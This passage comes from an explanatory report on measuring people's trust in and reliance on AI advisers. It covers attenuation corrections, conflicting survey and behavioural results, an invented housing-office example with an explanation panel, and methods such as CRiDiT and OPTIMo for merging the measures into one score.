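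Tasks that work well in experiments can weaken the correlation between questionnaires and behaviour, which Dang and colleagues call the reliability paradox. Experimenters prefer tasks that affect nearly everyone in the same way, because these give clear differences between conditions, but such tasks leave few differences between people for a questionnaire to predict. When 95% of a group follows the adviser, as in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, even a perfect measure of trust whose scores follow a bell curve can't correlate with that decision at more than about 0.47. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* cites a large study of impulsivity in which behavioural measures were less consistent from one test to the next than questionnaires were.

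Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them, which statisticians call attenuation. The correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(measurement reliability of ratings × measurement reliability of behaviour)

For TAIGHA, the observed correlation between trust and reliance is 0.35, and the trust items have a measurement reliability of 0.94. The measurement reliability of the behaviour is unknown because each person made only one decision that counted. If it were 0.40, the correlation corrected for measurement error would be 0.35 / √(0.94 × 0.40), or about 0.57. Trust would then account for about a third of the variation in reliance instead of an eighth.

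The answer depends heavily on the assumed figure. The table applies the same formula to Patton's average, assuming the questionnaires in those studies were as consistent as TAIGHA.

| Assumed measurement reliability of behaviour | TAIGHA (observed 0.35) | Patton's average (observed 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

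Assuming a low enough reliability can make trust and reliance look nearly the same. Below about 0.13, the formula gives TAIGHA a correlation above 1, which is impossible. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. Even if 0.40 is exactly right, the confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.49 becomes 0.33 to 0.80.

Measurement error can explain less of the gap in studies where each person makes more decisions. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, each participant judged 15 students, and trust ratings correlated with agreement at only 0.25. If one decision has a reliability of 0.40, the average of 15 has a reliability of about 0.91, by the same formula that gives Cronbach's alpha. With a questionnaire as consistent as TAIGHA, the corrected correlation is still only 0.27, so measurement error would explain very little of the gap in that study.

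### What the correction assumes and leaves unexplained

The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. TAIGHA's participants rated their trust just after deciding, so a passing mood or a wish to seem consistent could have affected both the rating and the decision. Shared errors like these can inflate the observed correlation, and the correction would then inflate it further.

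It also assumes that the two reliability figures capture the relevant kinds of error. The 0.94 shows how consistently people answered similar questions on one occasion, not whether they would give the same answers a week later. Kopka and colleagues calculated it from the whole sample, while the 0.35 comes only from the people who first disagreed with the AI. If trust varied more or less in that group than in the whole sample, the 0.94 would be different for that group.

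The corrected figure is of limited use for prediction. An office using a questionnaire to predict whether a reviewer will follow the next recommendation has to work with a noisy rating and a noisy decision, so the observed correlation is the relevant one. The corrected figure matters more to a researcher asking whether trust and reliance are related at all, but it still describes error-free versions of these particular measures. If a questionnaire actually measures how much people like the system, removing the noise gives a better estimate of how liking, rather than trust, relates to reliance.

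Random error also can't explain differences between averages. It makes a group's average less certain but doesn't push it in a particular direction, because it tends to cancel out over many people. The developers in METR's experiment believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and correcting for attenuation wouldn't remove that discrepancy. It also wouldn't widen the small difference between how often participants without feedback followed an always-wrong adviser (89% of the time) and an always-right one (90%). With about 40 people in each group, the true difference could be as large as 14 percentage points, but noise in individual decisions wouldn't have systematically made it look smaller.

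Dang and colleagues point out that some highly reliable behavioural measures still correlate weakly with questionnaires, and that correcting for low reliability doesn't always strengthen the correlation. Their second explanation is that the two methods capture different things. On questionnaires, people sum up how they usually behave in many situations, while behavioural tests record what they do in one unusual and tightly controlled situation. People also tend to perform at their best on tests. Those with manipulative or callous personalities, for example, say that they feel little empathy but do as well as others on tests of it, which suggests that they can empathise but usually don't.

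Something similar probably happens with trust. When a reviewer is asked how much she trusts the AI, she may think of its record over several months, but her decision on an application also depends on what is in the file and how sure she is of her own judgement. In the dissertation's own experiments, on managing a warehouse and detecting hostile ships, Patton found that people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves.

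## How to interpret conflicting results

Ratings, behaviour and performance are so loosely related that an evaluator who collects all three should expect them to conflict. Many of these conflicts have dull causes unrelated to trust. Four questions, asked in order, help to rule those out:

1. Do the measures cover the same people, tasks, period and version of the system?
2. Are they precise enough to disagree?
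3. Do they measure different things?
4. Have people's attitude and behaviour come apart?

Checking whether the measures cover the same system before trying to explain a conflict between them saves work. If a survey covers last year's AI and a log covers this year's, the results don't show that people use a system they distrust, so there is no need to explain why they would.

### A conflict over welfare advice

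Moffatt, White and colleagues (2006) worked through a similar conflict in *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research*. They tested whether advice on claiming welfare benefits improved the health and social lives of people over 60 in Newcastle. Standard questionnaires answered by 126 people showed almost no effect, but when the researchers interviewed 25 of them, the 14 who had gained money said it had made a considerable difference to their lives.

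Moffatt and colleagues considered several explanations for the conflicting results. The interviewees were slightly older and more often ill than the whole sample, but their health scores at the start were about the same. The trial was too small to detect anything but large effects. Some people who were entitled to money had not received any by the first follow-up, and the others had received it for only two months on average. The researchers then collected more data at 24 months, and both findings held up.

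Comparing what each method had measured finally explained the conflict. The questionnaires covered topics such as physical health, anxiety and depression. The interviewees talked about affording transport and paid help, and about "peace of mind". None of them thought that money would improve their existing health problems, so the two methods agreed on physical health.

Moffatt and colleagues list six approaches, the first of which is to treat the methods as fundamentally different. That approach belongs later, because an evaluator can explain away any conflict by saying, without checking, that the measures differ. *Beyond integration*, which discusses studies that combine interviews with statistics, says that a conflict may come from differences in sampling, timing or subgroups as well as in what the methods measure, so researchers shouldn't assume that one set of data is wrong.

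### Matching people, tasks, periods and versions

Measures of trust can conflict because they cover different tasks, which is easy to miss. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants followed advice more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers infer that people asked when they were unsure. If so, a log of requested advice would cover mostly the cases people found hard, while a rating at the end of the session would cover all of them. Someone who trusts an AI moderately could then appear from the log to rely on it heavily.

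The measures also often cover different people or periods. An office might log every reviewer's decisions for six months but get survey answers from only the third who chose to reply, in the week after an embarrassing mistake. Software updates can also change the AI, so the version people rated in March may not be the one they used in June.

Evaluators can avoid most conflicts between trust ratings and behaviour by collecting both measures on the same cases. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot study in which participants read about 21 fictional patients, accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation for each, and rated their trust in it. However, each decision may influence the rating that follows it.

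### Measures too vague to disagree

When an evaluator finds that trust rose but behaviour didn't change, the reason is often only that they measured trust more precisely than behaviour. Suppose a survey of several hundred reviewers shows a small but statistically significant rise in trust. A check of 100 decisions before and 100 after shows that reviewers followed the AI's advice 75% of the time before and 79% after, which is not a significant difference. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 16, so behaviour may have changed a great deal.

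Kopka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35, but the interval around it is wide enough that another study could find 0.25 without contradicting theirs. A noisier measure of behaviour could also lower the correlation.

Reviews can make a pattern look better established than it is. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, conclude that when people report less trust in an AI, their reliance doesn't consistently fall to match. But they reviewed only six studies, and they say only one deliberately exposed people to the AI's errors. In that experiment, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. The result is plausible, but one experiment can't establish how people usually respond to errors.

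### A reversal that pooling cannot explain

Combining data from different groups can create a relationship that exists in none of them. Suppose reviewers in one office trust and follow an excellent AI, while reviewers in another distrust and mostly ignore a poor one. Within each office, the more trusting reviewers follow the AI slightly less. If an evaluator pools the data from both offices, trust and following will still correlate positively, because the first office is high on both and the second is low on both. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

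*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to report a real case of conflicting results. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims, such as that a satanic-themed hotel was opening in Texas, with an AI's verdict on whether each claim was true. They could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. For each claim, they chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, another saw explanations of its verdict, and a third saw no real explanation. Afterwards, everyone answered ten questions about trust.

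| Group | Average trust (10–50) | Used the AI's verdict | Correlation of trust with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty explanation (70 people) | 33.4 | 51.8% | −0.35 |
| Verdict explanation (69) | 33.9 | 57.8% | −0.17 |
| No explanation (69) | 32.0 | 54.2% | −0.35 |
| Everyone (208) | 33.1 | 54.6% | +0.425 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. The 95% interval for the overall correlation is about 0.31 to 0.53, while the interval for the correlation of −0.35 in a group of 70 is about −0.54 to −0.13.

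Simpson's paradox doesn't explain the conflict either, because it requires groups with very different averages, and these groups' averages are nearly the same. The paper's test statistics imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 8.6 points for trust and 19 percentage points for use. (The figure for trust assumes that an F statistic printed as 0.091 should be 0.91, which fits the p-value beside it.) With spreads that large, the differences between the group averages add less than 0.01 to the overall correlation. If the correlation were negative in all three groups, the overall figure would have to be around −0.29, so the four correlations can't all be right.

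A scoring mistake probably doesn't fully explain the conflict. Two of the ten trust questions are negatively worded, and the researchers list them as reverse-scored. Forgetting to reverse them in one analysis would weaken a positive correlation but probably not make it negative, since the other eight questions would still be scored correctly. Recording "do more research" as use of the AI would reverse the sign, but the corrected group correlations would average +0.29, which is still too low to produce the overall correlation of 0.425.

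In the same paper, participants with more trust reported using the documents less, with an overall correlation of −0.29. The three group correlations given for use of the AI's verdict also average −0.29, so they may be the correlations for use of the documents, printed by mistake. This is a guess, and only the original data could confirm it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's authors, reprints the version later published at a conference, with the same four correlations and no explanation of the conflict.

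The overall correlation is more believable because it fits the regression slope that Warren and colleagues report and the spreads implied by their other statistics. The negative figures shouldn't support any conclusion about trust until somebody has checked them. They don't show, for example, that explanations make trusting people more careful, because the figure is −0.35 both with and without explanations.

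The reprint also renames the trust questionnaire "subjective reliance". It still measures attitudes, such as whether people find the AI honest, competent and comfortable to depend on. If the scores don't match how often people used the verdicts, a reader might wrongly conclude that two measures of reliance disagree.

### The main patterns and their rival explanations

If the measures are comparable, precise enough and correctly scored, the evaluator can interpret the pattern of results. Each common pattern has several possible explanations, and the data that revealed it are usually not enough to distinguish between them.

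| Pattern | Rival explanations | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings, low reliance | People are even more confident in themselves. The AI mostly confirms what they already thought, so they rarely switch. Using it takes too long. | Record first answers and confidence before showing advice. Make the AI quicker to use for a random half of people. |
| Low ratings, high reliance | People have no practical alternative. They use the output but check it carefully. They think the AI is poor but better than they are. | Offer a random half an alternative. Log the checking. Ask how accurate people think they and the AI are. |
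| Both high, poor outcomes | People accept too many mistakes. The cases are hard for everybody. The AI is good, but people do badly on the cases where they overrule it. | Score right and wrong advice separately. Score the AI alone and people alone on the same cases. |
| Both low, good outcomes | People are skilled and don't need the AI. They pick out the advice worth following. The cases are easy. | Score people without the AI. Compare how often they follow right and wrong advice. Add harder cases. |

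Self-confidence can strongly influence the first pattern. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence participants had in their own answer lowered their odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also points out that people may highly trust a system that agrees with them without properly judging its advice. These people would give high trust ratings but rarely change their answers.

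Low reliance is also not a fault in itself. *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment* describes experiments in which disagreement with an AI was associated with lower trust, and people gave conflicting advice less weight. The researchers decline to call this a failure because the experiments had no objectively right answers, so participants could have been resisting good advice or sensibly doubting bad advice.

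When evaluators see the fourth pattern, good work with little trust, they need to check how people did when the AI was right before concluding that distrust is healthy. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people dealt best with the AI's wrong predictions under the conditions they trusted least. But people who reject more advice of every kind will also catch more mistakes, and they will do worse when the AI is right, so this result alone is weak evidence about their judgement.

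### Students who doubted the AI and used it anyway

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) describe a clear example of low trust with high reliance. They interviewed eight computer science graduate students for about an hour each. The students compared pairs of answers to electrical engineering questions, one from a human source and one from an AI. Some answers were wrong, and some were unlabelled or mislabelled.

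The students said they trusted teaching assistants, who knew the subject and where learners struggled, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI but used it a lot. One called it "terrible at math" but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Another knew it made mistakes but liked using it without being judged, and admitted to using it "way more than I probably should".

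Pal and colleagues conclude that students' trust depends on how competent they think a source is, while their reliance depends on social factors such as privacy and availability. The interviews are good evidence that such reasons exist, and they are consistent with other causes of reliance besides trust, such as workload and pressure from managers. But eight volunteers can't show how common the pattern is, and the study used only the students' own accounts of their use, not logs.

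A student may use an AI often but check its answers against her notes and accept few of its mistakes, perhaps because she has little trust in it. A log would distinguish her from a student who copies the answers if it recorded whether students checked them. In the fact-checking study, participants followed the AI on 50% of claims when they said they had used the documents, compared with 64% when they had not, so people can check an AI's output and still use it.

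Pal and colleagues prefer the explanation that students use AI because they fear judgement and lack alternatives. A university could test this by giving a random half of its students anonymous access to a teaching assistant at night. If the explanation is right, those students should use AI much less than the others. If they use it just as much, they may trust it more than they admit, or find it faster. The result would matter because Pal and colleagues suggest that an AI could respond to repeated use by becoming less accessible, which could leave a student at 2 am with no help.

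### An explanation panel, worked through

In an invented example, a housing office adds a panel that explains each of its AI's recommendations. Twenty reviewers each decide 100 applications before the change and 100 after it, and the AI is right on 80 of each 100. The table gives the average per reviewer.

| | Before the panel | After the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1–7) | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Recommendations followed (of 100) | 75 | 75 |
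| Right answers followed (of 80) | 69 | 65 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 6 | 10 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 83 | 75 |
| Over-reliance | 30% | 50% |
| Under-reliance | 14% | 19% |

The three headline results conflict. Trust went up, following stayed the same and correct decisions fell by 8.

The measures cover the same reviewers and, if nobody updated it, the same AI. But the applications are different, and 80% accuracy both times doesn't mean that the mistakes were equally easy to spot. The office could have dealt with this by having half the reviewers decide batch X with the panel and batch Y without it, and the other half do the reverse. Suppose it did so and got the same averages.

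Precision depends on the number of reviewers. With one reviewer, the rise in over-reliance from 6 to 10 mistakes out of 20 would have a 95% interval from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 50, and the fall in correct decisions could also be chance. With twenty reviewers, over-reliance rises by 20 percentage points, give or take about 7, and correct decisions fall by 8, give or take about 2.5. These margins assume that decisions are independent. They would be wider if all the reviewers saw the same 20 mistakes, because everybody could then accept the same unusually persuasive one. If individual changes in trust had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the rise of 0.8 would have a margin of about 0.6 either way.

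The results conflict mostly because the measures record different things. The following rate counts how many recommendations the reviewers followed, while the number of correct decisions depends on which ones they followed. After the change, the average reviewer followed four more wrong answers and four fewer right ones. She still followed 75 in total, but made eight fewer correct decisions. Her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured as d′, fell from about 1.6 to 0.9. Before the panel, she got 3 more cases right than the AI would have alone, and afterwards she got 5 fewer.

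The panel therefore changed reviewers' behaviour as well as their attitudes. Greater trust alone probably doesn't explain the change in behaviour, because it should have led reviewers to follow more of the right answers too, and they followed fewer. Something seems to have changed which recommendations looked sound to them.

The panel may give equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, and this fluency may distract reviewers from better clues. Or reviewers may now read the panel instead of opening the applicant's documents. The office can check its logs to see how many documents reviewers open. If they open far fewer than before, the second explanation becomes more likely, and the office could test it by requiring reviewers to open the payslips before the panel appears. If they open as many as before and still do worse, the content of the explanations is more likely to be the problem.

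The rating can't show whether the reviewers now trust the AI too much. But the AI did not become more accurate, so its record gave them no reason to trust it more. Asking them to estimate its accuracy would have shown whether they were too pessimistic before or too optimistic afterwards.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that people became more confident over the stages of a decision, but seeing an explanation made them no more accurate than seeing the AI's answer alone. With the answer, they were right 49.8% of the time, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. An evaluator who measured only confidence would have recommended the explanations.

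In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved the results without clearly improving judgement. With explanations, participants followed 74.6% of correct advice, up from 69.9%, and corrected 37.7% of wrong advice, about the same as the 40.0% without them. Overall appropriate reliance rose by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers warn against inferring that participants got better at telling good advice from bad, because the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ reliably between correct and wrong advice. Participants may just have followed more advice, which improves results when most of it is correct.

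### Which measure should decide

The housing office's panel is a success on trust ratings, has no effect on how often people follow the AI's advice, and is a failure on correct decisions. Which measure the office should rely on depends on what it has to decide.

The decision to release a product should depend on how task outcomes with it compare with outcomes from what people would otherwise use. The panel lowers correct decisions from 83 to 75, so the office shouldn't release it, however much reviewers like it. If people can ignore the product, the office can measure its effect on everyone offered it, including those who never used it, so that the result also reflects how many people took it up.

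Someone training users needs behavioural traces scored against the right answers, because the fall from 83 to 75 alone doesn't show what to teach. Separating the cases where the AI's advice was right from those where it was wrong shows that reviewers are rejecting more right advice and accepting more wrong advice. Telling them to trust the AI less would probably make the first error more common and the second less common, so they need practice at recognising the AI's mistakes.

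Evaluators should judge safety by how often harmful mistakes get past the reviewer, giving more weight to the worst ones. Average performance can hide this, because reviewers who follow every recommendation of a very accurate AI will score well without catching any of its mistakes. Serious mistakes may be too rare to study in ordinary work, so evaluators may have to plant some, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. They need to plant many, because even reviewers who caught all of 60 planted mistakes might still miss up to about 5% of similar ones.

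The evaluator should choose the deciding measure before seeing the data. Suppose the panel had no effect and each of the three measures was equally likely to drift up or down, independently of the others. At least one would still improve seven times out of eight, and a team that wanted to release the panel could base its case on that one. The team could do this without being dishonest, because once the results are in, it is easy to find good reasons why the favourable measure was always the important one.

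In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) reports an experiment with 342 students in China. Students who could consult ChatGPT freely accepted 62.4% of its incorrect advice, compared with 39.7% for those who also had to reflect briefly before giving their final answer. Ren treats this acceptance rate as the main behavioural outcome, but acknowledges planning the sample size without singling out any one outcome, and for a simpler analysis than the one finally used.

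The choice of main result hardly matters in this case because both results favour the reflection prompt. The difference in acceptance of bad advice is large (p < 0.001) and would easily remain significant after a correction for testing four hypotheses. The prompt also improved the match between how much students thought they had relied on ChatGPT and how much they actually had. If it had improved that match but left acceptance of bad advice unchanged, readers would not have known which result should count.

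A measure chosen in advance can still be a bad one. If the housing office had chosen the following rate, it would have had to report that the panel made no difference. Moffatt and colleagues had this problem with their health questionnaires, which missed much of what people valued about the extra money. They reported both results, without treating the interviews as decisive, and used the conflict to recommend better measures for a full trial. An office that discovers too late that it chose the wrong measure can likewise report the result it promised, say what the other measures suggest, and test that on a new batch of applications. If the other measures reveal a serious danger, it should stop using the panel while it runs the test.

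## Whether to merge the measures into one score

An evaluator with a trust rating, a log of decisions and a task score can report them side by side, average them into a weighted index, or use them to estimate a hidden level of trust. A single number is easier to track, and software can respond to it while people work. But the measures are only loosely related, so a single number often combines conflicting results.

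### Averages and minimum standards

Averaging the measures into one score can hide a fall in correct decisions. After the housing office added its explanation panel, trust rose from 4.5 to 5.3 out of 7, reviewers still followed 75% of recommendations, and correct decisions fell from 83 to 75 out of 100. If the office rescales the trust rating to run from 0 to 1 and averages the three figures, its index rises from 0.72 to 0.74 because the gain in trust outweighs the fall in correct decisions.

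*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) proposes rules that require people to reach a minimum standard on each measure, so that a high score on one can't cancel a low score on another. Verí reviewed tests and questionnaires on how competently people use generative AI. In three studies, people's ratings of their own AI literacy correlated with their test scores at only about 0.06 on average, so averaging the two would combine nearly unrelated quantities. The rules still need validation, as Verí acknowledges, and somebody has to choose the minimum standards.

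Researchers who report measures side by side can see where they differ. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* analyses a single overall trust rating separately from longer scales, to check whether people's general judgement matches their more specific ones. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) also keep measures separate when assessing the AI itself. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, they score a system on five dimensions, including transparency, security and usability, and users can see these scores beside its performance figures.

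Merging two measures does little harm when they are almost the same, but ratings and behaviour are rarely that close. Ventura and colleagues combined their ratings of trust and trustworthiness because the two were nearly identical.

### A running estimate of the trust gap

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a test environment that merges ratings and behaviour while people use a chatbot. It estimates the person's trust and the system's trustworthiness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and tracks the gap between them.

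The trust estimate starts from a questionnaire. After each of the chatbot's responses, the participant accepts or rejects it and gives four ratings from 1 to 7: how dependable and how predictable the response seemed, how confident they are in themselves, and how critical the task is. The software turns the decisions and the ratings into two separate "opinions" about whether the system is trustworthy. In subjective logic, the method it uses, an opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For the decisions,

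belief = accepted / (accepted + rejected + 2)

disbelief = rejected / (accepted + rejected + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (accepted + rejected + 2)

trust estimate = belief + base rate × uncertainty

The base rate is the probability assumed before any evidence. Someone who has accepted seven responses and rejected one has a belief of 0.7, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With a base rate of 0.5, the estimate is 0.8. After 70 acceptances and 10 rejections, uncertainty would be about 0.02.

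The system's score depends on a human observer, who marks events as good or bad signs and enters their severity. The software divides the evidence into trustworthy, untrustworthy and undecided, and the score is the trustworthy share plus half the undecided share. The score starts at 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions.

Participants get an alert when the trust estimate differs from the system's score by more than 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks or 0.08 for hiring tasks. They see a warning to check the output if trust is too high, or a message that the system generally performs well if trust is too low.

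### How much the weights matter

Ding and colleagues gave behaviour a raw weight of 0.7 and ratings 0.3. The software squares these weights and rescales them to add up to 1, giving about 0.84 and 0.16. A plain weighted mean shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a participant's trust is estimated at 0.8 from behaviour and 0.4 from ratings, and the system's score is 0.65.

| Weights (behaviour, ratings) | Merged trust | Gap | Result |
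|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84, 0.16 | 0.74 | +0.09 | Over-trust |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.05 | Well calibrated |
| 0.16, 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.19 | Under-trust |

The same evidence gives all three possible results. Even squaring the weights changes the result, because the raw weights would give 0.68, close enough to 0.65 to count as well calibrated.

CRiDiT's rule is more complicated than this mean. It converts part of each opinion into uncertainty according to that opinion's weight, then combines the two opinions, giving more influence to the more certain one. The published formulas give about 0.79 if the 0.8 comes from seven acceptances and one rejection, the participant's self-confidence is middling, and both base rates are 0.5. Ding and colleagues left out a correction term to keep the software simple. Without it, combining two base rates of 0.5 produces one of about 0.66, which adds about 0.05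 to the result.

The ratings affect the score even less than you would expect from their weight. Under the published formula, the worst possible ratings give an estimate of about 0.3 and the best give 0.7, a difference that would change the plain weighted mean by only about 0.06. Any index has this problem if one part varies much less than another, so evaluators need to check the spread of each part as well as its weight.

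### What 15 sessions can show

Fifteen people used CRiDiT, five each on hiring, financial and legal tasks, for a total of 144 recorded steps. The sessions show that the software can keep both estimates up to date and record every alert, but they can't show whether anyone's trust was calibrated, because the system's score came from an observer's judgement rather than measured accuracy.

Every session began in "under-trust", before the participant had seen any responses. Initial trust averaged 0.66 on the questionnaire, compared with the benchmark score of 0.925. A participant would have needed an average answer above 6 out of 7 to avoid an alert. The software also counted worries about privacy and risk as signs of trust, because it did not reverse the scores for those answers.

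The gap exceeded the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps. Ding and colleagues set the strictest threshold for legal tasks, where they considered the risk highest. But those tasks triggered alerts least often (64%, against 82% for financial tasks) because their gaps were smaller.

In 16 of the 25 cases where the observer marked a decline in the chatbot's output, the trust estimate did not change. Participants may have missed the flaws or not minded them. But the published formula counts all decisions so far, so any new acceptance or rejection should move the estimate at least slightly. An unchanged estimate may mean that the software received no new input. The system's score also falls before the participant has seen the flawed response, so the software can record over-trust before the person can react.

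In all six cases where corrections to the chatbot's output followed over-trust, they narrowed the gap between the participant's estimated trust and the chatbot's score. But in three of these cases, estimated trust went up. The gap narrowed because a correction counts as good evidence about the chatbot and raises its score. That is reasonable if the correction fixed the problem, but it doesn't show that participants became better at judging the chatbot. The observers also chose when to intervene, and participants could see the estimates on screen, which may have influenced their ratings.

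### Trust as a hidden variable

The second way to merge measures starts from a theory about why they should be related. A hidden-variable model assumes that an unobservable level of trust affects both what a person says and what they do.

In a simple version, the housing reviewer's trust is either high or low, and both are equally likely at first. She overrules 10% of recommendations if her trust is high and 40% if it is low. When she overrules one, the probability that her trust is high falls from 50% to 20%. She then gives the AI a high rating, which she would do 80% of the time if her trust were high and 20% if it were low. The probability returns to 50%. Anyone who sees only the final 50% can't tell whether there are two strong, conflicting pieces of evidence or no evidence at all.

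Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced a more elaborate model, OPTIMo, in 2015. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, describes how it works for a person supervising a simulated drone that follows coastlines and roads. OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, which means that it updates the probability of each possible level of trust as new evidence arrives. Every three seconds, it first predicts how the drone's performance will have changed the supervisor's trust:

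expected trust = previous trust + constant + *a* × performance + *b* × change in performance

The model then assigns more probability to the levels of trust that best explain what the supervisor did. The evidence includes whether they took over the steering, whether they pressed a button for "trust gained" or "trust lost", and any trust rating they gave between sessions. The model also accounts for people taking over for other reasons, such as a change of route.

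Xu fitted the model separately to each person. One supervisor's expected trust rose by 0.0064 for every three seconds of good performance, fell by 0.0118 when the drone first failed, and fell by a further 0.0089 for every three seconds that the failure continued.

To test OPTIMo, Xu fitted it to five one-minute sessions from each of 21 people and predicted their trust ratings in five more. The typical error was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.12 for a version that updated only once per session. Predictions correlated significantly with ratings for 7 of the 21 people, compared with about 2 expected by chance. The average correlation for those seven was 0.88, but with only five ratings per person, a correlation had to be above about 0.8 to be significant. A running total of the button presses did about as well by this test, with significant correlations for 8 people, though its values aren't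 on the same scale as the ratings.

OPTIMo can show when measures conflict. If the drone keeps failing while the supervisor keeps pressing "trust gained", OPTIMo's probability distribution for trust can form two peaks, one at low trust and one at high trust. Xu recommends tracking the distribution's average because the highest peak can jump suddenly, but an evaluator who sees only that average will miss the conflict.

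Researchers also have to decide what the hidden variable represents, which can be difficult. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a model with hidden states of low and high trust to data from 16 people, and estimated a 94% probability that a participant started with low trust. The researchers suggest this was because of the participants' age and the failures they saw in practice trials. People new to a task may also act cautiously whatever they think of the robot, and a model could classify this caution as low trust.

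### Inferring trust without asking

If software could estimate people's trust from how they use an AI, there would be no need to interrupt them with questions. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested five ways of doing this. Participants made decisions with an AI's advice, learned the right answer each time, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. The simplest method used the AI's accuracy on the last five questions. Others used a running average of its successes and failures or compared its accuracy with the person's own. The most complex was a regression model that predicted how trust would change after each question.

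On 30 sessions held back for testing, the estimates' correlations with reported trust ranged from 0.25 to 0.51. The methods were worse at finding moments of especially high or low trust, when an intervention might help. None scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure that combines the share of such moments found with the share of alarms that were correct. A method that found half of the low-trust moments and raised false alarms half the time would score 0.5. Srinivasan and Thomason conclude that these methods aren't accurate enough.

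Sensors may help, at least in a laboratory. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements, heart activity and skin responses of 40 people as they read health information. Their models distinguished high from low reported trust 73% of the time and explained 35% of the variation in trust scores. Mouse movements are much easier to record, but in *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023) found little connection between these movements and trust among 146 people. Even with age, gender and self-confidence included, their models explained only about 1% to 8% of the variation in movements.

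*Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) calls such bodily signals "objective markers of user trust". But a model trained to predict people's ratings reproduces the flaws in those ratings.

### The case for a single score

Supporters of a single score want systems to adjust while people use them. Srinivasan and Thomason provide the best evidence that this could help. When doctors reported high trust, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When they reported low trust, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

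The researchers then had a small language model adjust its answers to science questions. It gave reasons for its answer when the person's trust was below 5 out of 10, and reasons for the alternative when trust was above 8. At those moments, people's accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 58.4% for people whose assistant didn't adjust.

But the assistant adjusted to each person's latest answer to one question about trust, so the experiment supports asking people about their trust often, not merging their answers with other measures. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be justified if the AI is much more accurate than the person. In that case, a system that argued against its own advice whenever trust was high could do harm.

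A single score also makes comparisons easier, but it can give very different cases the same value. The students Pal and colleagues interviewed might score 0.3 on trust and 0.8 on reliance for AI, but 0.8 on trust and 0.3 on reliance for human experts, so both would average 0.55. A university might conclude that students felt the same about AI and human experts, and miss that they avoided the people they trusted more.

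Critics also object that merging assumes the measures share a cause. This objection is serious for hidden-variable models. If ratings, behaviour and task scores all correlated at 0.15, Patton's average correlation between trust and reliance, only about 35% of the variation in their combined average would come from what they share.

A weighted index can combine measures that don't share a cause. A consumer price index includes both rent and bread because households pay for both, whether or not their prices move together, and it weights each by how much people spend on it. An office could likewise weight mistakes by the harm they do, and Srinivasan and Thomason suggest something similar for over-reliance and under-reliance. Before the panel, the average housing reviewer accepted 6 wrong recommendations and rejected 11 right ones. Afterwards she accepted 10 wrong ones and rejected 15 right ones.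 If accepting a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, total harm rises from 29 to 45. This single score is useful because each point is the harm done by rejecting one right recommendation. There is no comparable way to decide how many wrong decisions equal a point of trust.

Ding and colleagues now criticise their own score, the gap, because it "discards provenance": it doesn't record what produced it. A gap of +0.10 could appear because the person became more trusting or because the AI got worse, and these call for different responses. They want the next version to keep the evidence behind each side of the gap. For now, an office that needs a single figure can at least show its parts beside it.

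### What would justify a merged score

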